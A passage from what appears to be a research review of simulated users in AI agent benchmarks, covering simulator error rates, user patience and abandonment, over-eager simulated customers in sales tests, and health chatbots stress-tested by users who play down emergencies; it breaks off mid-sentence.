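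*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to banking, where the agent has to find the rules for each request among about 700 documents. GPT-5.2 played the user, and its instructions included conditional rules for important moments, such as what to reveal once the agent has frozen the customer's cards. Two annotators read 194 conversations, two for each task, and found critical errors by the simulated user in only four.

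How much these errors matter depends on how often the agent fails. The last column below gives the largest share of failures that critical user errors could have caused, assuming each such error led to a failure. The first three rows use GPT-4.1's failure rate, and the banking row uses the best agent's.

| Test | Conversations with critical user errors | Agent's failure rate | Largest share of failures explained |
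|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 6 of 50 (12%) | 26% | 46% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13 of 100 (13%) | 44% | 30% |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | 3 of 50 (6%) | 66% | 9% |
| τ-Knowledge, banking | 4 of 194 (2%) | 74% | 3% |

In retail, nearly half of the apparent agent failures could be caused by the simulated user. The problem becomes more serious as agents improve, because if an agent made no mistakes, every remaining failure would come from the simulated user or the benchmark.

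A low error rate with one set of users does not carry over to another. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the τ²-bench standard to 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark whose simulated users have adjustable personality traits, and found critical errors in 244 (28.0%).

The error rate of simulated users also depends on whether errors are counted per reply or per conversation. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 simulated-user replies (1.3%) were incorrect. If errors are independent, about 10% of conversations with eight such replies will contain at least one incorrect reply.

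Developers can screen out faulty conversations and rerun them. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, checks whether the simulated user withheld information the agent needed, or hung up in the same turn it gave that information. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that query health records, omitted conditions were the most common reason for a rerun (41.8%), followed by premature endings (19.5%) and departures from the instructions (15.6%). Correcting one type of error sometimes introduced another.

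Screening makes the score fairer to the agent, but it can also remove behaviour that people show. Customers leave out conditions too, but they can still answer when a good agent asks about them. A simulated user cannot answer after sending its stop token, so it would make sense to discard only conversations in which no agent could have succeeded, and to keep those in which the user was merely vague or forgetful.

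The audits measure how well simulated users obey their instructions, not how closely they resemble people. Critical errors were rare, but Shi and colleagues concede that their simulated users do not vary in expertise or write ambiguous or ungrammatical messages. An agent could do well with these users and still have trouble with a customer who answers the wrong question.

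## Patience and the users who give up

Someone phones an automated timetable line to ask when the next bus to the airport leaves. The system gets the name of the caller's stop wrong three times, and the caller hangs up, still wanting the answer. The caller has run out of patience, which is how many turns or how much trouble a user accepts before leaving. Willingness is whether the user wants the outcome on offer. A customer who hears a price and decides not to buy is unwilling, however patient. Persistence means continuing to pursue the same goal after a refusal or an error. A user can be persistent but impatient, like a caller who hangs up after two errors and rings back five minutes later.

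A typical simulated user has plenty of patience, so when an agent succeeds with it, the tester can't tell whether the success depended on that patience.

### Recruited and real callers on one bus line

Ai and colleagues studied Let's Go, a telephone line that gives bus times in Pittsburgh. Members of the public used it at night and at weekends, when the transport authority's staff were off duty. The researchers compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls by 39 recruited participants, all native speakers of American English from the University of Pittsburgh. Participants practised for two minutes and made three assigned calls from a landline in the laboratory. Their pay did not depend on completing the tasks.

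The completion rate was 80.7% for participants and 67% for the public. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be about 4 to 24 percentage points. A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search its database and told the caller the result, even if the result was that it did not cover the route. Calls therefore counted as failures when the caller hung up early, but as successes even when the caller got times for the wrong bus.

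Participants had longer dialogues and said more in each turn. Members of the public interrupted, asked for help and pressed the telephone keys more often. The researchers suggest that participants were more patient and tried harder, which seems likely, but other differences could also have affected completion. In the opening turns, 20% of the public's utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the participants'. Many members of the public also asked about a route they already knew, while participants had to get from one place to another. One of the three assigned journeys required a change of buses, which the system did not explicitly handle, so the participants' completion rate might have been even higher with easier tasks.

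The two sets of calls had similar overall proportions of dialogue acts, such as giving information or answering yes or no. A simulated user could therefore match real callers on this measure and still give a completion rate that is far too high.

### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

Three years later, several research teams built competing systems for the same bus line. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a controlled test followed by a live one. The callers in the controlled test were mostly speech researchers, who followed eight scenarios and usually did not know Pittsburgh. The three most stable systems then took calls from the public for 14 days each in July and August 2010.

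The table gives outcomes as percentages of calls. The columns for the three kinds of failure come from multiplying out the categories that Black and colleagues assigned by hand. The word error rate measures how inaccurate the speech recognition was.

| System and test | Correct answer | No answer | Wrong "no bus" answer | Wrong timetable | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, controlled | 64.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 26.3% | 38.4% |
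| System 1, live | 60.3% | 18.5% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 43.8% |
| System 3, controlled | 89.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 9.3% | 27.9% |
| System 3, live | 64.6% | 14.0% | 17.9% | 3.5% | 42.5% |
| System 4, controlled | 74.6% | 9.6% | 0% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| System 4, live | 71.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 35.7% |

System 3 was clearly the best in the controlled test, but System 4 was the best with the public. Black and colleagues attribute much of this difference to speech recognition. The two systems had nearly the same word error rate with researchers, but System 3's rose much more with the public. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the public's answers easier to recognise. The researchers who called in the controlled test may have depended less on such guidance, so the test may have shown little of its benefit.

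Patience may explain part of the drop. Live calls were shorter for all three systems (for System 1, an average of 111 seconds instead of 155), and calls without an answer became much more common for Systems 1 and 3. Black and colleagues suggest that the controlled callers were more patient, or that the public gave up because recognition was worse, and both could be true. Some callers also hung up because their bus had arrived. The live figures exclude another 138 calls in which the caller never spoke. Some of these were dropped connections, but others may have come from the least patient callers.

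System 1 is the most instructive case because its overall failure rate hardly changed (35% in the controlled test and 40% live). Wrong timetables made up 75% of its failures with researchers but only 18% with the public, while the share of failures that were calls without an answer rose from 9% to 47%. The total variation distance between the two distributions of failure types is 0.57. The controlled test recorded only 32 failures, but a shift this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Developers who relied on that test would have fixed the timetable lookup first.

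### What a patient user hides

If tests with researchers role-playing bus passengers can miss this much, tests with a simulated user that never leaves will miss more, especially when the agent succeeds slowly. Suppose an agent asks for a customer's postcode three times, opens the wrong order twice and then exchanges the right lamp. Many real customers would have left before the exchange, but the final database is correct, so the agent scores 1, the same as one that needed five turns. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, also bases its verdicts partly on whether the agent made the required account changes, and reports latency separately.

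Reporting speed separately is better than leaving it out, but readers still can't see how much the delay would lower the success rate. *SAPIENT* (Du, Peng and Ning, 2024) compares systems that recommend products by asking about preferences. A conversation succeeds if the simulated user accepts a recommendation before a fixed maximum number of turns. On a film data set, HutCRS succeeded in 90.2% of conversations and averaged 4.16 turns, while MCMIPL succeeded in 88.2% and averaged 3.61. But if users continued after each turn with probability 0.85 and, for simplicity, every conversation took the average number of turns, HutCRS would succeed with about 54% of users and MCMIPL with about 58%.

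Delays measured in seconds are even easier to miss, because the wait between two messages has no effect on a language model playing a customer. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't test latency. When Nubank later replaced the model behind its card agent, the time within which 95% of replies arrived fell by 25%. That could matter to a customer with a lost card, but it wouldn't have changed how the simulated customers behaved.

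Repeated questions and loops disappear from the results in much the same way. A simulated user answers the same question a third time, or keeps rephrasing until the agent understands, and the task ends in success. If the loop never ends, a quality check may count this as an error by the simulated user. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building simulated users, includes a check that fails a simulated user for sending the same sentence twice in a row. Language models do sometimes repeat themselves by mistake, but a tester who discards every such conversation may also lose evidence that the agent was stuck.

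A test with a patient user also can't show how the agent treats someone who is about to leave. A good agent might notice the signs and offer a menu, a human colleague or a way to resume later. An agent that responds to "forget it" by asking for the postcode again has a serious fault, but testing won't reveal it if no simulated user says that.

### When real users leave

The best evidence on when customers abandon a chatbot comes from *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 17,136 exchanges between a Taiwanese bank's chatbot and 1,685 users in 2017. In 9.4% of exchanges, the chatbot misread or failed to recognise a request within the scope of its service. The study counted users as having abandoned the chatbot if they did not return for more than ten days.

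After a first failed exchange, 14.9% of users abandoned the chatbot, and 25.9% did so after a second failure in a row. At these rates, a chatbot that fails twice in a row loses about 37% of the affected users before it can try a third time. A simulated user that always tries again gives the agent a third chance that those users would not. A single failure preceded 45% of abandonments. Users who had been through four or more failures were less likely to leave, probably because the impatient ones had already gone.

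The kind of failure also affected whether users left. When customers added an explanation to an earlier message and the chatbot replied that it did not understand, more than half abandoned it. The rate was about half that when the chatbot mistook the explanation for a different request. The first kind of failure occurred only about 40 times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they suggest that patience depends on more than the number of turns.

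The average user had only 1.7 sessions with the chatbot in three months, so some of these users would not have returned even after a perfect answer. To measure the effect of a bad reply, a researcher needs to compare them with similar users who got a good one.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the logs of 15 language models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison is possible because the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. It covers only requests that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. Of the 13 combinations of model and data set with precise enough estimates, seven showed significant drops of 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them refused users seemed to write more often, because many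 retried.

The adjustment made a big difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. Most of the raw gap came from users who tended to stop early anyway, so a tester who copies raw leaving rates into a simulated user may greatly exaggerate how many users a better reply would keep.

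These recent results come from older models, and the logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. *MonitrLLM* (2026) asked people to judge their own conversations with language models, and the ones they called failures averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successes. Long conversations signalled trouble more often than interest, though the people in them had not yet given up. Neither study shows how often customers abandon a current customer-service agent, which is the figure a developer of such an agent would need.

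### Turn caps, patience settings and stopping rules

Many tests limit how long a simulated user stays, usually with a fixed cap. The cap is 10 turns in *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical triage chatbots, and 40 in *Beyond IVR* (2026), which tests customer-support agents. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, allows 100 turns and ignores any signal that the session is over until the conversation reaches 10 turns.

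A cap on turns stops runaway conversations and saves money, but it simulates patience poorly because a 40-turn cap gives an agent no incentive to finish in five. The simulated users in *SIM-UT* could leave before the cap, but they mostly did so because they were satisfied, so their early exits are weak evidence about patients who give up.

Research on search engines has better rules, which base the decision to leave on what the user has seen. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a searcher who stops after finding enough relevant documents, and another who stops after examining too many irrelevant ones (the "disgust rule"). A third rule stops the search at whichever point comes first. In a test of a customer-service agent, the simulated user could leave when it has what it wanted or after a certain number of failed exchanges. The tester would need to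 record the two kinds of exit separately, since only the second is a failure.

Patience can also be an explicit setting, but this does not guarantee that it works as intended. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, give each simulated user a patience $p$ and an inclination $i$, which is the user's attitude towards completing the goal. The probability that a dialogue of length $l$ succeeds is $1/(1+e^{-h})$, with

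$$h = \frac{p}{l} + \tanh(i)\,F + 0.5\,A$$

where $F$ is 1 if the user's last action was feedback, $A$ is 1 if the agent's last action was an answer, and both are otherwise 0. Patience affects only whether the dialogue counts as a success, not when the user leaves. Bernard and Balog set $p$ to 0.9 for patient users and $-0.9$ for impatient ones, and call their choice of weights "somewhat arbitrary".

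For impatient users, the formula wrongly makes longer conversations more likely to succeed. If the agent ends with an answer and the user gives no feedback, an impatient user's dialogue has a 55% chance of success at length 3 and 61% at length 20. This happens because the formula divides a negative patience value by the conversation's length, which brings it closer to zero as the conversation grows. The study was about how to compare simulators and did not depend on realistic patience, but a developer who reused the formula to penalise slow agents would reward them instead.

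Other simulators model only part of what impatience does. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), prompts make the simulated user express one of three levels of anger after a failure or a long delay, but expressing anger is not the same as leaving. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details of an image before generating it. Some of their simulated users ran out of patience and stopped answering, so the assistant had to work with the details it had. The researchers chose the distribution of patience by hand, but in 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant still produced closer matches to the intended images with fewer questions. Hand-chosen patience levels can therefore be good enough for training an agent to be brief, though they can't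 predict how many users will give up on a slow agent.

### Fitting patience to data

Call centres have long kept the records needed to better simulate users who give up. *RehearsalBench* (2026) simulates a contact centre using a call archive from the Technion, a university in Israel. It estimates patience, which is how long each type of caller will wait for a member of staff before hanging up, and separately estimates persistence, which is how likely a caller who hung up is to ring again.

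Estimating patience from such records takes care, because a caller who gets an answer after one minute shows only that they would wait at least that long. Suppose 100 people call, ten hang up during the first minute, and staff answer 60 at the end of it. Of the 30 still waiting, six hang up during the second minute. Only 16 of the 100 callers gave up, but 10% of those waiting hung up in the first minute and 20% in the second. If staff had answered no one, about 28% would have hung up within two minutes ($1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$), assuming the callers who got through were as patient as the rest. Chat agents raise the same problem, since a user who gets a refund at turn 3 never shows whether they would have stayed until turn 10.

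For chat agents, a tester could let a simulated user leave with probability 14.9% after one failed exchange and 25.9% after a second in a row, as in the Taiwanese bank's logs. A trained predictor could take more of the conversation into account. *Predicting and Exploring Abandonment Signals in a Banking Task-Oriented Chatbot Service* reports one built from the logs of 1,373 users, with an F1 score of 0.80 for abandonment. (F1 combines the share of predicted abandonments that were real with the share of real ones that the model caught, and its maximum is 1.)

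Either method would copy the patience of one group of users with one chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the bank's customers gave up readily because they could use its website or app, contact its staff or visit a local branch instead. People who called Let's Go at night had no staff to turn to, so the bank customers' leaving rates could be badly wrong for them.

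## Users who decide against what the agent offers

A user's patience makes little difference when they don't want what the agent is offering. A parent who hears the price of a matchmaking service and writes "no need" might well have given a faster or more accurate agent the same reply. Tests of agents that sell, raise donations or negotiate should mainly measure the user's decision.

When a test assigns users a goal, it can't show whether they would have decided against what the agent offers. This applies to recruited participants as well as simulated users. A test based on the lamp instruction can show whether the agent carries out an exchange correctly, but not whether a customer would have wanted the exchange.

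Some sales benchmarks give their simulated customers a reason to refuse. In *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, 2026), twelve buyer personas resist and challenge a sales agent for up to twenty turns. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes a propensity to buy and a buying style into each customer's prompt, at five levels from easy to adversarial. This is partly because language models are easy to persuade, and a simulated customer might otherwise give in to any argument. The average score of six sales models fell from 6.79 out of 10 with easy customers to 4.98 with adversarial ones.

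Here too, the tester chooses how willing the customer is to buy, but it is unclear how much this setting affects the decision. In about 2,000 conversations, the average assigned propensity to buy was 0.33 for customers who agreed to buy and 0.31 for those who did not. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that their score doesn't simply repeat the setting. But if customers had bought with the probabilities in their prompts, and those probabilities varied widely, the buyers' average should have been clearly higher. To find out whether simulated customers decide as people do, researchers need records of real people deciding whether to spend their own money.

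### Sales conversations with real payments

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking platform, who were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these, 793 led to a verified payment and 1,997 did not. Chen cut each buyer's conversation at the first payment so that later service messages could not reveal the outcome. Chen uses "decision fidelity" to mean how well simulated users reproduce the way real users' decisions develop, as distinct from how well they imitate people's writing.

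Chen cut off the transcript of each real conversation just before one of the parent's messages. A language model received the conversation up to that point and a profile of the family, including education, income and the child's age, and wrote the parent's next message. Chen then compared this message with the one the parent had sent. The cuts came at 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages, which gave 1,109 pairs from 374 conversations (193 with a payment and 181 without). Both messages in a pair follow the same history, so nothing earlier in the conversation can explain a difference between them.

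A language model sorted every message into one of five stages, which Chen numbers by how close the customer is to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). This number is the engagement depth, and the bias for a pair of messages is

$$D = \text{depth of simulated message} - \text{depth of real message}$$

In one case the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting, and the simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering. The bias for that pair is +3. Chen averages the bias within each conversation and then across conversations.

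With Claude as the simulated parent, the average bias was +0.40 for customers who did not buy and +0.09 for those who did. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages were resisting and 21.9% were considering, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of simulated messages. Deciding messages made up 4.3% of both the real and simulated sets, so the simulation did not add purchase decisions. Instead, the simulated parents kept considering the offer when many real parents were turning it down. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, had almost the same biases (+0.43 and +0.10). Chen calls this the "disengagement deficit" and suggests that it comes from training, which rewards language models for being helpful and engaged and shows them few examples of people losing interest.

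Chen also concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but the bias of +0.09 for buyers averages errors in opposite directions. It was +0.20 at the first stopping point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. The simulated messages also put buyers in the considering stage too often, in 46.6% of cases instead of 33.7%.

### What a pushy agent would gain

Chen also sorted 595 of the pairs by what the sales agent had just done. The table shows the percentage of real and simulated replies in two of the stages.

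| Agent's last move | Pairs | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Building rapport | 19 | 21.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Sales pitch | 161 | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 169 | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answer to an objection | 94 | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |
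| Reassurance | 67 | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

Simulated parents differed most from real ones after a sales pitch, when 75.2% of them considered the offer, compared with 45.3% of real parents. They also considered it too often after the agent answered an objection or pushed to close, but about as often as real parents after its other moves. Chen adds that the missing resistance is concentrated on the pressure tactics, but the table doesn't support this, because simulated parents' resistance was 8.2 percentage points lower than real parents' after both a push to close and a neutral question.

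Suppose a developer trains a sales agent with simulated customers and gives it one point whenever the customer's next message is in the considering stage. The agent loses half a point for each pitch, because pitches annoy people. If the percentages in the table held no matter when the agent made each move, a pitch to real customers would earn 0.42 points more than a neutral question (0.453 − 0.035) before the penalty, which is not enough to offset it. With simulated customers, the gain would be 0.71 points (0.752 − 0.047), so the agent would learn to pitch. This is only a rough guide, because agents tend to pitch when customers already seem interested. Chen did not train an agent, so the harm to training is a reasonable inference, not a tested result.

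A pushy agent also wastes time on people who won't buy. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 sales calls by a European telecommunications firm. They trained a language model to decide, 60 or 90 seconds into a call, whether the salesperson should give up. On calls set aside for testing, following its decisions would have cut total call time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales. Human salespeople tended to wait for an explicit "I'm not interested", which rarely came early, while the model used subtler signs. If simulated customers ask about price where real ones would say "Busy", a sales agent has fewer of these signs to learn from.

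### The simulator does not know who will buy

Telling the simulated parent that it may lose interest reduces the overall bias but barely changes the gap between non-buyers and buyers. Chen tried this on 200 conversations, with a prompt saying that parents may be uninterested, impatient or evasive and that the model should not "feign interest out of politeness". The bias over the whole sample went from +0.24 to −0.04, but the gap only went from 0.30 to 0.29. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the simulator still showed too much interest when playing non-buyers and now showed too little when playing buyers. Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem.

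This conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulator sees only the history and the profile, while Chen sorts the results by whether the customer later bought. Suppose that at one point in a conversation, half of all customers answer at depth 3 and go on to buy, while the other half answer at depth 0 and leave. Nothing the simulator sees shows which half a customer belongs to. A perfect simulator would therefore answer at depth 3 half the time and at depth 0 the other half, for an average of 1.5. Its bias would be $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$ for buyers and $1.5 - 0 = +1.5$ for non-buyers, a gap of three stages even though the simulator has made no mistake.

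More generally, suppose a share $b$ of the customers with a given history go on to buy, and the average depth of the next message is $r_B$ for buyers and $r_N$ for non-buyers. A perfect simulator's average depth is $b\,r_B + (1-b)\,r_N$, so its biases are

$$\text{non-buyers: } b\,(r_B - r_N) \qquad \text{buyers: } -(1-b)\,(r_B - r_N)$$

and the gap between them is $r_B - r_N$. This is zero only if buyers and non-buyers write equally engaged next messages on average. In a sales conversation they rarely will, because "no need" is itself a sign that the customer won't pay.

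Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated one forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information and another who deliberately forecasts 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the first and 2.51 for the second. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the second forecaster looked better. They recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome.

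Chen's robustness checks don't remove this objection. Chen correctly argues that any error affecting buyers and non-buyers equally cancels out of the gap, but a simulator that lacks the outcome is biased in opposite directions for the two groups. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek doesn't help, since neither model has information about who will pay. The gap also grew during the conversation, from 0.05 at the first stopping point to 0.15 at the second and 0.71 at the third. Chen attributes this to real customers losing interest in a way the simulator can't track. But 90% of the way through a buyer's messages, payment is close, so the real message may already be an agreement to pay, which the simulator can't reliably predict.

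Chen's proposed target for better simulators, a gap of zero, would be a mistake. In the example above, a simulator could reach zero only if it was given the outcome. With many different histories, it could also reach zero by overreacting to every hint of interest or doubt, which would make it less realistic.

A fairer test would first establish how large a gap to expect. For each stopping point, a researcher could take the next message from another real customer with a very similar history and score it as if a simulator had written it. Because these messages are real, the resulting gap would be roughly that of a perfect simulator. The researcher could also train a predictor on other conversations to estimate each customer's chance of buying from the history alone. If simulated customers were too keen even when the predictor put that chance near zero, they would be ignoring information they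 had. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* summarises Chen as finding that simulated customers "compress real group differences", but without one of these tests nobody can tell how much of that compression is a fault in the simulator.

### Simulated customers are still too keen

The overall bias doesn't have this problem, because a perfect simulator would match real customers on average. But the overall bias depends on the mix of customers. Chen's sample is about half buyers, while buyers account for only 28% of the platform's conversations, so the last column of the table below weights the two groups by their actual shares.

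| Simulated parent | Non-buyers | Buyers | Gap | Overall bias, actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek, original prompt | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 | +0.02 |

With the original prompt, the simulated parents were clearly too engaged. In the actual mix, about 23% of real messages would be resisting and 25% considering, compared with 14% and 42% of simulated messages. The finding that simulated customers respond unrealistically to sales pitches also holds, because the agent's pitch comes before the customer's reply and is part of the simulator's input.

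Allowing the simulator to lose interest removed nearly all of its overall bias, although with only 200 conversations the remaining bias could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to +0.13. A simulator with no overall bias and a gap of 0.29 between buyers and non-buyers would score about +0.08 for non-buyers and −0.21 for buyers, close to the +0.10 and −0.19 that Chen found. A successful prompt could therefore produce about the same result that Chen presents as the failure of prompting.

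It could also come from a simulator that is negative at random. There is some evidence that the original simulator missed clues in the history. Its messages showed resistance about equally often for non-buyers (13.5%) and buyers (13.6%), while the real rates were 25.1% and 16.0%. Non-buyers had presumably shown more reluctance earlier in their conversations, so a good simulator should have resisted at least somewhat more when playing them. It is unknown whether the new prompt corrected this. It is also unknown whether the new prompt made the response to pitches more realistic, because the breakdown by the agent's last move covers only the original prompt.

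The surviving results depend on how a language model labelled the messages, and no person checked the labels. A model might read a real parent's hurried "Busy" as a refusal when the parent was simply busy. This would exaggerate real resistance and make the simulated parents look too keen by comparison. When Chen had DeepSeek label 150 of the conversations, the biases were larger (+0.56 and +0.20), so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's labels alone, though both models could make the same mistake. Chen also notes that these parents often refuse indirectly to be polite, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere.

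Simulated shoppers can also misjudge how people respond to a change in a website. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on a change in how an Asian shopping platform ranks products. The platform had already measured the change's effect on clicks in a controlled experiment with real users. Two versions of GPT-6 acting as shoppers overstated the effect by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. Several smaller models trained to imitate shoppers showed less than a third of the effect, and the best of these showed 71%. Because the direction of the error varies between simulators, it is hard to correct with a fixed discount.

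### Customers who say nothing

Chen's experiment didn't measure walking away, although the paper's title refers to it. Each comparison needs a real customer's next message, so it includes only customers who were still writing. If a parent read the price and never replied, the data includes the parent's earlier messages but not the silence that followed. The simulator couldn't stay silent, because its task was to produce a reply. Chen acknowledges that the method covers only the next message and expects complete simulated conversations to make the problem worse.

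Records of online shopping do include people who leave without saying anything. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions. Shoppers ended 27,433 of them by closing the window and 4,432 with a purchase. The researchers gave language models the real history of a session and asked for the next action. A common error of the models that relied on prompts alone was to keep shopping or buy when the real shopper had left. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models have learned to complete tasks, which in many tests of web agents means buying something.

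After training on real sessions, a small model scored 34 out of 100 at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase, while DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models without such training, scored 20. Low scores are partly unavoidable, since nobody can tell from a list of clicks exactly when a shopper will lose interest, and the models were not given the product pictures. The excess of purchases is better evidence of a fault, because a simulator can get the overall rate right without predicting each shopper's choice correctly. However, these shoppers were clicking through web pages, and people may find it harder to drop out of a conversation.

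### Shoppers with permission to quit

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated shoppers leave when explicitly told they may. The researchers first collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes with a chat agent that recommends products. The researchers chose the category, such as footwear, but participants followed their own taste and could stop at any point without choosing anything. They therefore had more of the decision to make than a user following a τ-bench instruction, but they did not have to pay for anything they chose.

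Participants did not know that there were two agents. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful one, and the rest went to one instructed to misread requests slightly, ask off-topic questions and add irrelevant fun facts. People reported frustration more often with the unhelpful agent (0.16 compared with 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 compared with 0.38). Most conversations lasted three turns or fewer, and those with the unhelpful agent ended slightly sooner.

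The simplest simulated shopper was a Gemini model whose prompt told it to quit if it felt "overly annoyed". Meshi and colleagues ran 300 conversations with each agent and compared their lengths with those of human conversations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic measures the largest gap, at any turn, between the shares of conversations in two groups that have ended, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. It was 0.79 with the helpful agent and 0.87 with the unhelpful one, compared with 0.03 between two random groups of human conversations. Conversation length was among the largest differences the researchers found.

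The statistic doesn't show which conversations were longer, but Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research article also called *ConvApparel*, describe this simulated shopper as "unnaturally polite and patient" with the unhelpful agent. It seems to have rarely left, although it was allowed to. Simulators that drew on the human conversations came closer to them in length, with values between 0.34 and 0.67, but were still far from the human baseline.

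Permission to disengage seems to have worked much better in Chen's experiment than in this one, but the prompts and measures both differed. Chen's prompt gave examples of cold replies and told the model not to raise payment unless the parent had shown real interest, while the shopping prompt also told the model to find a suitable product. Chen looked at single replies, and Meshi and colleagues looked at whole conversations, where slightly too much patience at each turn adds up. Meshi and colleagues did not test a prompt without the permission, so the size of its effect there is unknown.

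Their design does avoid the problem with sorting by outcome. Shoppers were randomly assigned to agents, so a researcher can compare how people's and simulated shoppers' behavior changes when the agent gets worse, without knowing who would have bought. A sales platform could do the same by randomly assigning customers to a pushier or a gentler agent and recording who pays and who leaves. *Controllable User Simulation* describes a second set of shopping conversations collected under the same protocol. Those participants were also paid, so the conversations can't show how people decide when their own money is at stake.

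## Failures that persistent and difficult users bring out

Simulated users that stay when real ones would leave give a poor estimate of how many customers an agent loses. But their persistence helps developers find other failures, including those that are rare, appear only late in a conversation, or are too dangerous to wait for. For example, if a pregnant woman can talk a health chatbot out of sending her to hospital, its developers need to find out before it happens with a real patient.

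### Emergencies that the user plays down

*SIM-UT* tested for this failure in three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a hearing support service in South Africa, a diabetes coach for women in Kenya, and a screening service for a lung rehabilitation programme in India. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, each with a persona, such as a busy parent, and a scenario, such as a child with a fever and a stiff neck after an ear infection. Local staff checked the personas and scenarios against real conversations. The simulated users revealed their symptoms gradually over up to 10 turns, and in some scenarios then played down a symptom that the chatbot had correctly treated as an emergency.

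The chatbots often gave way when users played down their symptoms. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, said her baby was moving less, then added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. At turn 4 the Kenyan chatbot dropped its warning and told her this "can be normal". Another user was bleeding at 18 weeks and suggested that sex had caused it and that it had already stopped. The chatbot agreed that this was usually not a problem and closed the conversation at turn 9. *SIM-UT* describes such remarks as adding no new clinical information. Strictly speaking, the claim that the bleeding had stopped was new information, but it didn't make the bleeding safe to ignore, so the chatbot should have kept to its advice.

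*SIM-UT* gives a rate only for Kenya, where the chatbot initially held its position in two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the software around it, both versions (one built on ChatGPT, the other on the medical model MedGemma) held in every scenario. In the bleeding case, the revised chatbot withstood six attempts in a row to change its advice. The user said, among other things, that the amount was tiny, that she didn't want to waste the hospital's time and that her partner was still at work. But a chatbot can also hold a position that is too weak. The revised South African chatbot refused seven times to say that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

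Some failures came from the software around the model. It ended one session when the user said thanks, although the chatbot had just raised a concern about her blood pressure. In another session, the chatbot referred the user to a clinician and the software sent her back to the main menu, so her next message, about hearing "voices telling me to harm the baby", reached neither the chatbot nor a person. A simulated user that stopped after the referral would have missed this failure. In the early Kenyan rounds, the software also let the chatbot's memory carry over between scenarios, and the chatbot once addressed a farmer as a new mother. This carryover may have affected the rate of two in nine.

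The bleeding failure came one turn before the limit, so longer conversations might well have revealed more failures. If real users had an 85% chance of continuing after each turn, only about 27% would reach turn 9. But a frightened person looking for reassurance may stay much longer than someone exchanging a lamp, and *SIM-UT* notes that real conversations with these chatbots are longer than the simulated ones, so the simulated user may not have been persistent enough in this case.

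### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

Seven failures in nine scenarios show that these emergencies can be missed, but not how often real patients would be affected. The simulated users always played down their symptoms, while only some patients do. The overall rate is a product:

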